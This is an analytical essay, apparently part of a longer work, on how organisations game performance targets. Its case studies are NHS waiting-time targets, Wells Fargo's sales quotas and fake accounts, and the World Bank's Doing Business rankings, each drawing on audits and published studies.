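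States propose their own targets and negotiate them with the federal government, so they have the same reason to propose low ones as a sales manager whose bonus depends on beating a forecast. But under the U.S. Department of Labor's *TEN 03-26*, a 2026 notice, a statistical model adjusts the targets at the end of the year for the state's economy and the people it served. A state that enrols people who are easier to employ should therefore face a higher target. The state also cannot know the final target in advance, which makes it harder to report just enough successes to reach it. The model can adjust only for characteristics in the records, so a centre could still gain by choosing applicants who seem unusually motivated.

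States assess their local areas in a similar way. Illinois workNet's *Performance Policy and PY 2024 Local Assessments* (2026) gives a worked example in which a local area achieves 75.6 per cent against a negotiated target of 76.0. The adjustment lowers the target to 73.3, which raises the area's score from 99.5 to 103.1 per cent of its target. To pass on any single indicator, an area needs only 70 per cent of its adjusted target, or 51.3 per cent in this example. Few areas are likely to be close enough to that threshold for a few well-timed reports to affect whether they pass.

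America Forward's *Stronger Outcomes by Design* (2025) urges Congress and the Department of Labor to expand contracts that pay training providers according to outcomes. Such payments would give the firms and colleges that do the training a direct financial interest in how their results are counted, whereas JTPA's awards added to a centre's budget for later trainees.

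## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

Hospital care in England's National Health Service (NHS) is free to patients, so when demand exceeds what hospitals can provide, people wait. In the early 1990s some waited more than two years for a non-emergency operation. The government of the time made hospitals compete for contracts, but waits were still long when Tony Blair's Labour government took office in 1997. From 2000 that government set maximum waiting times and held managers responsible for meeting them. The limits applied to trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services.

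| Service | What trusts had to achieve |
|---|---|
| Emergency departments | Admit, transfer or discharge 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival, from December 2004 |
| Ambulances | Reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes |
| Non-emergency admissions | Have nobody waiting more than 18 months by March 2001, 15 by March 2002, 12 by March 2003, 9 by March 2004 and 6 by December 2005 |

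By 2008 the limit for non-emergency care was 18 weeks, according to OHE's *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*.

From 2001 to 2005 the government also published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each trust. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes this as "naming and shaming". The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets into an index, in which a few key targets, including those for waiting times, counted most. Managers of trusts that did badly could lose their jobs. Trusts that did well gained more freedom from central control and could keep some of their surpluses.

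### Government by targets

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this regime "targets and terror", compared it to Soviet planning, and argued that government by targets rests on two assumptions.

One assumption behind the targets is that the part of performance the government measures can represent the whole. Hospitals could count waiting times fairly easily, but had few good measures of whether treatment worked. A trust could therefore earn three stars with a dangerously poor clinical service, or none with an excellent one. One study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its critical care for adults.

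The other assumption is that the government can keep gaming to an acceptable level. Bevan and Hood thought this depended on the people being judged. Some staff report their own failures, and others try honestly but neither volunteer their failures nor hide them. A third group broadly share the government's goals but game a target when they have a reason and an opportunity. A few reject the goals and falsify records to hide it. Targets can work if most people belong to the first two groups and stay there. But an honest manager who misses a target may lose a star while a neighbour who adjusts the figures keeps one, so honest managers learn that they can be penalised for honesty.

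When a trust reports that it has met its target, a minister cannot tell whether the trust is performing well overall, whether it has neglected unmeasured work, whether it has met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or whether someone has changed the data.

### Faster care and altered clocks

The reported improvements were large. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department. Between April and June 2004, only 5.3 per cent did, even though more people were using these departments. In 1999–2000, some ambulance trusts reached only 40 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Three years later, after the target had become important for star ratings, the worst trust reached nearly 70 per cent. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for admission, compared with 10 per cent of those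 waiting in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

Some of the ambulance figures were false. If crews record their times honestly, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly with each extra minute of response time. At some trusts, the number jumped just before eight minutes and dropped sharply afterwards. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. Trusts also differed in when they started the clock and which calls they classed as life-threatening. The share of emergency calls classed this way ranged from less than 10 per cent to more than 50 per cent.

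Other ways of gaming the target did not involve falsifying response times. Bevan and Hood report strong allegations that some ambulance trusts moved depots from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more people within eight minutes. This would have helped town residents at the expense of people in rural areas. A trust could still meet the 75 per cent target if enough of its calls came from towns.

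Emergency departments found several ways to meet their four-hour target. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the week when the government measured performance. The extra staff helped only the patients who came that week. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of treating them within four hours, which could delay those ambulances in reaching other emergencies. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for each emergency patient they admitted. One response was to put trolleys in hallways and call them beds.

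Patients' accounts also suggest that the official figures were too favourable. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had. People may misremember how long they waited, so the difference does not measure falsification directly.

Auditors also found problems in the lists for non-emergency care. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 records. Junior staff made some of the changes by following incorrect procedures, but other changes appeared deliberate. The Audit Commission then spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

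In one of the worst cases, a major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. This effort substitution required no false records, so an auditor could have confirmed every waiting-time figure without discovering it.

In *Gaming in targetworld*, Hood (2006) used documents and interviews with senior officials, and found the three classic forms of Soviet gaming in the British system: the ratchet effect, effort substitution and letting good results slip towards the threshold.

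Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. They called this an "audit hole" and noted that ministers had little reason to look for evidence that might cast doubt on their own success. They proposed independent audits, in-person inspections and some randomness in what the government checked and when, much like the random checks that Courty and Marschke suggested for job-training centres. They did not recommend abolishing targets, because the alternatives had problems too.

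### A comparison with Scotland

In 1999 the United Kingdom gave new administrations in Scotland and Wales control of their health services. Scotland kept a 12-month limit for most patients, but did not publish each hospital's waiting times or threaten managers who missed the limit. Because England and Scotland had followed similar policies until then, researchers could use Scotland to estimate what would have happened in England without its new regime.

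Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared the change in long waits in England and Scotland between 1997 and 2004. They attributed the difference to the English regime, so if long waits fell by five percentage points in England and rose by one in Scotland, the regime's estimated effect would be a six-point reduction. They estimated that, relative to 1997 levels, the regime cut the share of people on the list who had waited more than six months by about a fifth, more than nine months by about 35 per cent, and more than a year by about 60 per cent.

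Scotland had no "terror", but its published waiting times were also misleading, so comparing them with England's required some care. They left out patients who had postponed treatment, were temporarily unavailable or had a condition of low clinical priority, among others. In December 2002 this removed about 30,000 of the 109,000 people waiting. The published figures showed almost nobody waiting more than a year, but many people on the full list had waited that long.

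England's published list also made progress look greater than it was. When patients postponed an admission, hospitals generally restarted their waiting time, and they did not count time during which a patient was suspended from the list. Propper and colleagues therefore also reconstructed the list from the records of patients whom hospitals later admitted. These records count the whole wait from the decision to admit. The researchers' estimates imply the following shares waiting more than 12 months in England:

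| Source | 1997–98 | 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|
| Published waiting list | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Reconstructed from patients' records | 6.5% | 2.9% |

By the second measure, waits of over a year fell by more than half but did not disappear. Gaming explains only part of the difference between the two measures, since some patients had good reasons to postpone an operation. The reconstructed list also leaves out people who died or recovered before admission.

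Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, examined how long patients had waited before treatment. They estimated that targets reduced the average wait by 13 days and the 90th percentile, the wait that one patient in ten exceeds, by 55 days. Short waits lengthened by about a day.

These reductions are relative to Scotland, where waits were getting longer. The study's results imply that the average wait fell by about four and a half days in England and rose by about eight in Scotland. At the 90th percentile, it fell by 21 days in England and rose by 34 in Scotland. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the assumption that English waits would have lengthened too. Waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a course similar to Scotland's, which makes that assumption more plausible. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi,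 2009) made a similar comparison between England and Wales and also found a reduction, according to Propper and colleagues.

English hospitals shortened waits without treating fewer people. Non-emergency admissions rose by 11 per cent relative to Scotland, and hospitals added 8 per cent more patients to their waiting lists. Propper and colleagues found no relative fall in emergency admissions or in how long patients stayed, and no sign that hospitals had put urgent patients behind those closest to the time limit. However, hospitals did remove or suspend some patients from the lists in response to pressure from the targets.

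The researchers concluded that these removals had not harmed patients' health, because death rates had not risen. But death rates don't measure harm such as the eye patients' loss of sight, and a national average can also hide serious harm at one hospital.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the targets from that of published results or threats to managers' jobs, because England introduced all three together. Health spending rose in both countries too. When Propper and colleagues allowed for the number of NHS staff, the estimated effect on waits of over six months fell by about two-fifths, though it remained clear.

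### The four-hour limit and deaths

England had no systematic records of emergency waits from before the four-hour target, so researchers could not compare them in the same way. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, instead used the spike in patients leaving just before four hours. Their data covered 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The government had by then lowered the target from 98 to 95 per cent of patients. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed it in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, roughly twice what it earned from an average emergency patient.

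They began by estimating how many patients would have left at each time without the target. They assumed that the target had little effect on patients who left in under three hours or after 400 minutes, and drew a smooth curve through those parts of the data to fill in the middle. The curve implied that, without the target, fewer patients would have left just before four hours and more would have left later. The target cut the average stay by seven minutes for all patients, and by 21 minutes for those who left between three hours and 400 minutes. Patients who would have stayed past four hours without the target, but left before then because of it, left an average of 59 minutes earlier.

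The effect on deaths was harder to estimate because the patients who stay longest are often the sickest. Suppose that without the target, 10,000 patients would leave in the last hour before the limit, and 200 of them would die within 30 days. The target adds 5,000 sicker patients to this group, of whom another 200 would have died. If faster care made no difference, there would be 400 deaths among 15,000 patients, a rate of 2.67 per cent. If only 344 die, the rate is 2.29 per cent, which is higher than the original 2 per cent even though there are 14 per cent fewer deaths than expected.

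Gruber and colleagues found a 14 per cent reduction in deaths within 30 days among the patients affected. After a year the reduction was about 3 per cent, so some of these patients had gained only a few months. If the benefit lasted for just one year, the policy cost the government about $43,000 for each year of life saved.

The target also distorted medical decisions, making hospitals 4.6 percentage points, or 12 per cent, more likely to admit an emergency patient. These extra patients received no measurable increase in hospital treatment, which suggests that staff admitted many of them only to end their measured wait. Because the government paid hospitals for each admission, its spending on the affected patients rose by about 5 per cent.

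Extra admissions could have saved lives, so Gruber and colleagues tested this explanation. Among patients with more dangerous conditions, the target shortened stays more and prevented more deaths, but it did not cause a larger rise in admissions. On days when wards were full, it led to fewer extra admissions but prevented about as many deaths. Both patterns suggest that greater speed, rather than extra admissions, saved lives. However, the researchers acknowledge in a summary for VoxEU that these comparisons do not prove the cause.

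The estimate of lives saved also depends on which patients staff chose to hurry. If staff had picked the healthiest of those likely to exceed four hours, deaths would appear to fall even if faster care did no good. Patients on either side of the limit were similar in age and in how likely they were to have arrived by ambulance. The patients staff hurried had slightly worse medical histories, which would, if anything, make the estimated benefit too small. Staff might still have chosen patients based on something not in the records.

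According to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*, a study of more than five million patients in England between 2016 and 2018 found one extra death for every 82 people who waited six to eight hours for admission. Patients who wait longest may differ in other ways, so the study does not by itself show that the delays caused the extra deaths.

### How the same spike can mean different things

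As with executives' profit goals, bunching at a limit does not by itself prove gaming. A spike can appear because ambulance clerks change 8.5 minutes to 7.9, which helps no one, or because emergency doctors see patients after three and a half hours instead of five, which may save lives.

Researchers can distinguish real changes in care from falsified waiting times by looking at events that staff could not change by altering the records. In the emergency departments, tests, admissions and deaths all changed around four hours. Gruber and colleagues also examined the final digits of recorded times, which should be evenly spread if staff record them honestly, and estimated that staff had falsified less than 1 per cent of the times. Many hospitals narrowly missed the target and paid large fines, which would make little sense if they could easily have invented the times.

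Even when recorded times are accurate, a spike in departures just before four hours can reflect shorter waits for some patients and longer waits for others. Suppose ten patients would have stayed five hours, but staff now finish treating them after 3 hours 55 minutes. To make time for this, staff keep 20 other patients, who would have left after three and a half hours, until 3 hours 55 minutes as well. The first group saves 650 minutes in total and the second loses 500. Ten more patients are treated within four hours, but total waiting falls by only 150 minutes. The exchange may still be worthwhile if the first ten are much sicker.

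Gruber and colleagues found signs of such exchanges, but only among patients with similar expected stays. When many people were close to the limit, new arrivals who would normally have stayed three to four hours waited longer. Patients likely to leave sooner did not face the same delay.

Once a patient had waited four hours, the target also gave the hospital no further reason to treat them quickly. A hospital that cared only about the target would leave that patient until last, much as an executive below a bonus floor stops trying to raise the year's profit. Doctors care about more than the target, which reduces this effect. A second time limit, such as the 12-hour one, gives managers another reason not to leave such patients waiting.

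### Do the gains justify the distortion?

Supporters of the targets point out that decades of other policies had failed to end very long waits. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, in a passage quoted by LSE, where Bevan was a professor, wrote that there was "no doubt" the approach worked by focusing managers on waiting times. A later comparison by the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, found that England had shorter waits than the other UK countries despite spending less and employing fewer staff per head. But HSJ, a magazine for health managers, cautioned that the data were old, hard to compare and did not cover the quality of results.

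Critics argue that an average gain cannot excuse harm to patients whom the targets ignored, and that a culture of fear leads staff to hide problems. Neither of the large statistical studies measured that culture, and both would have missed many kinds of non-fatal harm. But most of the evidence of gaming comes from inspections, surveys and individual scandals, which show that gaming happened but not how the harm from it compares with the benefit of faster treatment.

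The evidence is strong enough to conclude that at least some of the improvement was real. It is weaker on whether England could have achieved it with less harm. Better audits might have prevented much of the false reporting without slowing treatment, but they would not have protected the eye patients. Protecting them would have required the government to count follow-up appointments too, or inspectors to ask the clinic what it had stopped doing.

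### Waiting lists and league tables in 2026

The government has promised to restore the 18-week standard by July 2029. The Health Foundation's *Two years down, three to go* (2026) examines whether progress is stalling. Turner (2026), in *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million*, reports that the list stood at 7.37 million treatments in August 2026 after rising for a second month. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) judges that performance has stabilised under Labour, but that competing demands make the government unlikely to achieve any of its NHS goals.

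The number of patients whom emergency departments deal with within four hours can rise while performance gets worse. A department that deals with 75 of 100 patients in time one year and 80 of 110 the next sets a record, but its share falls from 75 to 73 per cent. The headline of NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) celebrates the number rather than the share. The National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for* accepts that there has been some improvement. In November The Health Foundation's *Urgent and emergency care already experiencing record demand ahead of difficult winter* (2026) drew attention to the pressure on these services. Lister's *Latest NHS England PR spin misfires as resources fall short of demand* (2026), written for a campaigning website, described the gains NHS England was advertising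 that month as very small.

The size of the waiting list is an even less direct measure of treatment. Trusts regularly check their lists, a process the NHS calls validation, and remove invalid entries, such as duplicates and patients who have died, recovered or paid for private treatment. This makes the list more accurate and saves staff from offering unneeded appointments. But in 2025 NHS England paid trusts for removing entries, which gave them a financial reason to remove people who still needed care.

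Suppose a trust has 1,000 people on its waiting list. In one month 100 join, the trust treats 90, and it removes another 40 through validation. The list falls to 970, although the trust treated fewer people than joined. If all 40 removals were correct, the trust has corrected an overcount. If ten of those people still need an operation, the trust has hidden part of its backlog, and those patients may have to start again with a new referral.

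Removals already happened in the period that Propper and colleagues studied, when about 15 per cent of people who left English lists each quarter did so without being admitted. To find out whether a list shrank because patients were treated, an auditor would first have to separate the patients whom hospitals treated from those they removed. The auditor could then ask a random sample of the removed patients whether they still needed care. Trusts would have less reason to guess which patients no longer need care if they were paid for each correct removal and faced a larger deduction for each wrong one.

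In September 2025 the government also began publishing league tables of trusts, which revived the public comparison that the star ratings had provided. A trust's position depends on how other trusts perform, so it cannot know in advance exactly what result it needs and has less scope to aim just above a threshold. But a trust can still rise in the table by neglecting what the table leaves out, and trusts near the top have as much reason to do this as those near the bottom.

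A maximum wait also gives nobody a reason to treat patients long before the limit. *Half of ICBs delaying patient care by imposing 'minimum waiting times'* (Dean, 2026) reports an investigation by the medical journal *BMJ* into the 36 local boards that pay for NHS care in England. To control their budgets, 17 of the boards had told hospitals to make patients wait at least 12 to 16 weeks for some procedures, including hip, knee and cataract surgery. Even if a hospital had an operating theatre free in week six, the board would want the patient to wait, and treatment in week 16 would still meet the 18-week standard.

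## Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, judged the strength of its customer relationships by how many of its products each household had. A household with a checking account, a savings account, a credit card and a mortgage at one bank probably relies on that bank, and each product can bring in revenue. Selling more products to existing customers is called cross-selling. From at least 2000 until 2016, Wells Fargo published a "cross-sell metric", the average number of products per household in its retail business, and told investors that cross-selling was the foundation of its business.

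Wells Fargo's strategy of selling more products to existing customers came from Norwest, a bank it merged with in 1998. Executives said publicly that staff based sales on what customers needed, but branches had quotas for the number of products sold. Thousands of employees met these quotas by selling products that customers did not want or by opening accounts without the customer's knowledge.

Two documents give the fullest account of the scandal. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) presents the findings of four independent directors, whose lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* lists what the bank admitted in 2020 to settle a criminal investigation. The directors were investigating a company their own board had overseen, and Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of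 Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that they largely ignored the board's part in the scandal. Tolstedt, the executive the directors criticised most, declined to be interviewed.

### From a ratio to daily quotas

Carrie Tolstedt ran the Community Bank, the division that included the branches, from 2007 to 2016. She and Matthew Raphaelson, her head of planning, were responsible for the yearly sales goals, which rose almost every year until 2013. People in the division called them "50/50 plans" because its leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. The division passed the goals down to regions, then branches, then individual bankers.

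Employees could check their progress on scorecards updated daily, and "Motivator" reports ranked districts against one another. Shelley Freeman, who ran the Los Angeles region until 2009, told staff in an email that she hated numbers beginning with a 9 because they meant the region was short of 100 per cent. During a January sales campaign, her district managers lined up in costumes, and each manager ran past them to a whiteboard to report sales. By 2012 Freeman had concluded that rankings encouraged more bad behaviour than good.

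Bankers earned bonuses for reaching sales thresholds. In early 2012, according to the Wells Fargo directors, a banker could earn $250 for the quarter by averaging about nine qualifying sales a day, $500 by averaging 11, or $800 by averaging 13. In a quarter of about 60 working days, going from nine to 11 meant making about 120 more sales for another $250, or about $2 a sale.

Keeping the job was worth far more to employees than the incentive pay. After 2010 the bank also tied performance ratings to the sales goals, and many employees believed they could be dismissed for missing them. Witnesses said this sometimes happened, but the investigators did not establish how often. The division's leaders compared the division to a chain of shops and accepted high staff turnover, which never fell below 30 per cent a year between 2011 and 2015.

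### From pressure to falsification

Some of the gaming required no false records. Bankers held back accounts in December to count them towards the January campaign. They also talked customers into duplicate accounts and signed up their own relatives. One branch manager's two daughters, husband, brother and father had 81 accounts between them.

Many such accounts stayed empty. The bank tracked its "funding rate", the share of new checking and savings accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. This rate fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. To discourage empty accounts, the bank rewarded bankers only for funded ones. One investigation file describes a rule that a new account needed $100 before the banker got credit for the sale.

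Some staff then gamed the safeguard. A banker could open a second account in a customer's name, move $100 into it from the customer's first account, and later move it back. The customer had no more money at the bank than before, but the sale now counted and the funding rate rose. This practice became known as simulated funding. Other employees briefly deposited their own money.

Managers could also treat the funding rate as a minimum to meet. Pam Conboy, who ran the Arizona region, told a district manager to keep branches above the guideline of 87.5 per cent, but reminded the manager of the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. Tolstedt held Conboy up as a model, and the bank sent other regional leaders to study her methods.

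The bank rewarded staff for enrolling customers in online banking, which required an active debit card, so some employees ordered cards without permission and made up PINs. They also entered false phone numbers and email addresses, which kept customers from finding out about the accounts and kept the bank from reaching anyone who might rate the branch poorly in a satisfaction survey.

The directors' lawyers read 1,341 files on employees who had been dismissed or had resigned after investigations. Junior staff often said that a branch manager had directed the misconduct, but in only nine files did anyone accuse a district manager, one level higher, of explicitly ordering it. Employees frequently blamed sales pressure and seldom mentioned bonuses. They had an incentive to blame their bosses, and the lawyers did not choose the files at random. Still, fear of losing their jobs is a more plausible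 motive for the misconduct than a bonus of about $2 a sale.

### What the numbers count

In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published the scandal's best-known figure, the two million accounts that staff may have opened without permission. The CFPB's own findings, in its *Consent Order* (2016), were smaller and less exact. The bank neither admitted nor denied them at the time, but in 2020 it made broader admissions about a longer period.

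| Number | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 1,534,280 | Deposit accounts that the bank's analysis flagged as possibly unauthorised and possibly subject to simulated funding | May 2011 to July 2015 |
| 565,443 | Credit-card applications that the same analysis flagged as possibly unauthorised | May 2011 to July 2015 |
| Hundreds of thousands | Deposit accounts that the CFPB found staff had opened without consent | January 2011 to September 2016 |
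| Tens of thousands | Credit cards that the CFPB found staff had applied for without consent | January 2011 to September 2016 |
| Millions | Accounts and products that the bank admitted were unauthorised or fraudulent | 2002 to 2016 |
| More than 23,000 | Employees whom the bank referred for investigation over sales practices | 2011 to 2016 |
| More than 5,300 | Employees whom the bank dismissed for sales violations involving customers | 2011 to 2016 |

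It is hard to prove from bank records alone that an account is false. One suspicious pattern is a transfer of exactly the minimum opening deposit from another of the customer's accounts, followed by no further activity. A banker creating a false account could leave this pattern, but so could a customer who opened a savings account and forgot about it.

The number of dismissals does not measure how many people worked under pressure, because the sales goals covered the whole branch network. The division dismissed about 1,000 people a year, or about 1 per cent of its staff, which implies a staff of roughly 100,000. Most of them worked in branches or call centres.

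The direct cost to customers was small. According to the bank's analysis, about 85,000 of the suspect deposit accounts had incurred some $2 million in fees, or about $24 each. But the bank later admitted to the Department of Justice that it had also damaged some customers' credit ratings and misused their personal information.

### Why the measure kept rising

The cross-sell metric counted unused products until the bank closed them. The bank usually closed an empty checking account within 90 days, but an unused debit card could count for up to four years.

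During 2013 the metric rose by 0.11, to 6.16 products per household. The bank admitted that 0.04 of this increase came from adding a service for sending money abroad to the list of products, a change it did not disclose, and that the remaining 0.07 came from growth in products that nobody had used for at least a year. Yet it told investors that it had achieved record cross-selling.

Forged accounts explain little of the inflation in the metric. Consultants working for the Wells Fargo directors removed all unfunded accounts, suspected cases of simulated funding and possibly unauthorised credit cards, which lowered the metric by at most 0.04 products per household in any quarter. By contrast, the division's leaders recognised that as many as 10 per cent of the products counted, or about 0.6 per household, had gone unused for 12 months. Much of the gap between the metric and its goal therefore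 probably came from products such as idle debit cards, which many customers may have agreed to take.

Useless accounts also raised the next year's goals. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 products, of which customers want only 800. If the next goal is 5 per cent higher and customers still want only 800, the branch must sell 1,050, and the number of useless products must rise by 25 per cent, from 200 to 250. Soviet factory managers held back output when producing more would similarly raise their later targets, but bankers who expected to leave within a year or two had less reason to hold back sales.

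In early 2015 the bank began to describe the metric as counting products "used" by customers, although executives knew that many went unused. Some months later the division developed a version that counted only active products but never published it, partly because Tolstedt and others feared that investors would ask about past sales practices.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, also alleged in its *Complaint* (2020) against Tolstedt that she had approved delays in removing unused accounts so that the removals would coincide with events that raised the metric. She settled the case in 2023 without admitting or denying the allegations, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported.

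### Warnings that changed little

In 2002 Wells Fargo discovered that almost everyone at a branch in Colorado had gamed a sales promotion. Two years later, a manager in its internal investigations group reported that gaming cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The manager concluded that staff felt unable to meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. Two other banks had dismissed far fewer people after changing their incentive schemes, and the manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or dropping its goals. The chief auditor, a senior lawyer and personnel staff received the report, but a later memorandum to Tolstedt left out its findings.

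Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and the number per employee nearly tripled. Part of the increase could reflect better reporting, but the funding rate fell over much of the same period, which suggests that the quality of sales was also falling.

John Stumpf, the chief executive, was reassured in 2013 when he learned that the bank dismissed only about 1 per cent of the division's staff each year for such violations. He took this to mean the other 99 per cent were doing their jobs properly. In May 2015 he wrote to a colleague, "This is not systemic." But the 1 per cent included only people the bank had caught. If investigators caught one offender in five, about 5 per cent of staff would have cheated. The total number of offenders also kept growing, because the bank dismissed a different 1 per cent each year.

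Regional leaders told Tolstedt and Raphaelson that the goals were producing worthless accounts. The two executives generally took these objections as attempts to negotiate easier goals. Their suspicion had some basis, since managers do plead for easy targets, as Jensen observed of corporate budgets, but it gave the executives a reason to dismiss honest warnings. They also regarded some worthless accounts as a normal result of selling. According to many witnesses, Raphaelson thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to gain one good one.

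Other departments each dealt with part of the problem. Lawyers looked at the cost of lawsuits by dismissed employees, which was low. Auditors found that the bank detected cheating and dismissed those responsible, so they rated the process "Effective" without asking why so many people cheated. Good customer surveys also reassured Stumpf, although some branches had altered phone numbers to keep unhappy customers from being surveyed.

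The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the practices in late 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015. The board's risk committee then asked how many people the whole division had dismissed. Executives gave it a figure of 230, which covered only the dismissals from one investigation. The division's full figures, which included resignations, were 1,229 for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014. Directors learned of the 5,300 dismissals only when the bank settled with regulators in September 2016.

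### Penalties and repairs

The 2016 settlements cost the bank $185 million in penalties. Of this, $100 million went to the bureau, $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and $50 million to Los Angeles, according to the CFPB (2016). The company's market value fell by about $7.8 billion after the announcement.

In 2020 the bank agreed to pay another $3 billion and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on criminal charges while the company meets their conditions, as reported in Business Insurance's *Wells Fargo to pay $3B to US authorities to resolve account probe*. The $3 billion included $500 million for misleading investors, which the SEC planned to distribute to those harmed.

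Almost all the employees who lost their jobs before the scandal became public worked in branches. Senior executives were penalised later. The board cancelled or reclaimed about $69 million of Stumpf's pay and $66 million of Tolstedt's, and dismissed four other leaders of the division, including Raphaelson, Freeman and Conboy. Stumpf agreed to a $17.5 million penalty in January 2020, according to American Banker's *SEC charges ex-Wells Fargo execs with misleading investors*, and paid the SEC a further $2.5 million (SEC, 2020). Tolstedt agreed to pay the SEC $3 million (SEC, 2023) and, in a separate criminal case, to plead guilty to obstructing a bank examination.

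Wells Fargo ended product sales goals on 1 October 2016. It then raised the fixed share of branch employees' pay and based their bonuses on customer service and retention. It began emailing customers to confirm new accounts, and planned at least 15,000 inspection visits to branches a year. The emails let customers check each sale, unless staff have entered a false address. The new bonuses still depend on measures of customer service, and staff had gamed such measures before.

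In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, limited Wells Fargo's growth until it improved its governance and controls. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit in 2025, which shows that it was satisfied with how Wells Fargo was run, but not how branch staff have behaved since the quotas ended. The directors' report appeared only six months after the quotas ended, too early to show whether staff behaviour had changed.

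### Quotas, structure, controls or dishonest staff

Individual dishonesty alone cannot easily explain the misconduct, although employees did choose to forge signatures and most people who worked under the quotas were never dismissed for doing so. The rate of dismissals and resignations over sales misconduct per employee quadrupled between 2007 and 2013. Suspected simulated funding was most common, relative to staff numbers, in California and Arizona, where some managers pushed especially hard for sales.

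The bank's decentralised structure better explains why the problem lasted. Executives ran their divisions under the motto "run it like you own it", and the Community Bank's risk officer reported to Tolstedt. Tolstedt also told a regional leader to stop discussing the sales goals with the bank's chief risk officer. However, a more powerful head office might still have kept the quotas, since Stumpf was the main champion of cross-selling.

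Weak controls made cheating easier, but bankers who cheated still risked dismissal. That risk may have failed to deter them because they could also lose their jobs for missing their sales goals. Suppose a banker believes that missing the goal carries a 20 per cent chance of dismissal, and that meeting it by cheating carries a 5 per cent chance. For someone who cares only about keeping the job, cheating is safer. Better monitoring would make cheating riskier, and removing the quota would mean that honest bankers no longer risked dismissal for missing it.

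The Wells Fargo directors concluded that the sales goals and the pressure to meet them were the root cause of the misconduct, and that only abandoning the goals could definitively solve the problem. The evidence fits the first conclusion well, but the second is harder to establish because from 2013 the bank reduced the goals and strengthened its monitoring at about the same time. The goals for 2013 and 2014 remained unachievable, yet suspected simulated funding fell steadily from late 2013, and the funding rate passed 95 per cent by 2016, while quotas were still in force. Tighter controls therefore probably helped, but they did not end the misconduct, since employees still faced 958 allegations in the first quarter of 2016.

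## The World Bank's Doing Business index

The World Bank, which lends to governments and advises them on development, issued 17 editions of a report called *Doing Business*, the last dated 2020. The report scored up to 190 economies on how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized domestic company, and from the 2006 edition it ranked them all. Although the Bank paid governments nothing for a better rank, presidents set target ranks, ministries rewrote rules to reach them, and government officials lobbied the Bank's staff. The Bank ended the report in 2021, after investigators found that its own officials had improperly changed some countries' data.

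### From an imaginary company to a rank

To compare countries, the Bank's researchers described an imaginary company and asked local experts what the rules would require of it. More than 15,000 lawyers, accountants and other professionals answered for the 2020 edition, according to the World Bank's *Data notes* (2019). Some were government officials, so interested parties supplied part of the data, as banks did for the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR.

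For the topic of starting a business, the company had five owners, between 10 and 50 employees and an office in the country's largest business city. Its founders knew every rule in advance, wasted no time and paid no bribes. The World Bank's *Starting a Business methodology* lists four measures: the number of procedures, the days they take, their cost, and the minimum capital the founders must deposit. The Bank converted each result y into a score out of 100:

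score = 100 × (worst − y) / (worst − best)

The best value was the top result any country had achieved since 2005, and the worst was close to the poorest on record. The Quality of Government Institute, a research group in Gothenburg, gives the best values as one procedure and half a day. The Business Standard's *What singles out the top 10 best nations to do business?* gives the worst as 18 procedures and 100 days.

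Suppose a country requires nine procedures that take 30 days, but no fees or minimum capital. It then merges three of the procedures into one online form, which also halves the time.

| Measure | Before | Score | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 9 | 52.9 | 7 | 64.7 |
| Days | 30 | 70.4 | 15 | 85.4 |
| Cost | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Minimum capital | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Average for the topic | | 80.8 | | 87.5 |

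The overall score was the average of ten topics, so a gain of 6.7 points on this topic added only 0.67. But many countries had almost the same score. In the World Bank's *Doing Business 2020* rankings, only half a point separated the 65th country from the 73rd. If the 73rd had made this reform and no other country had changed, it would have climbed at least eight places.

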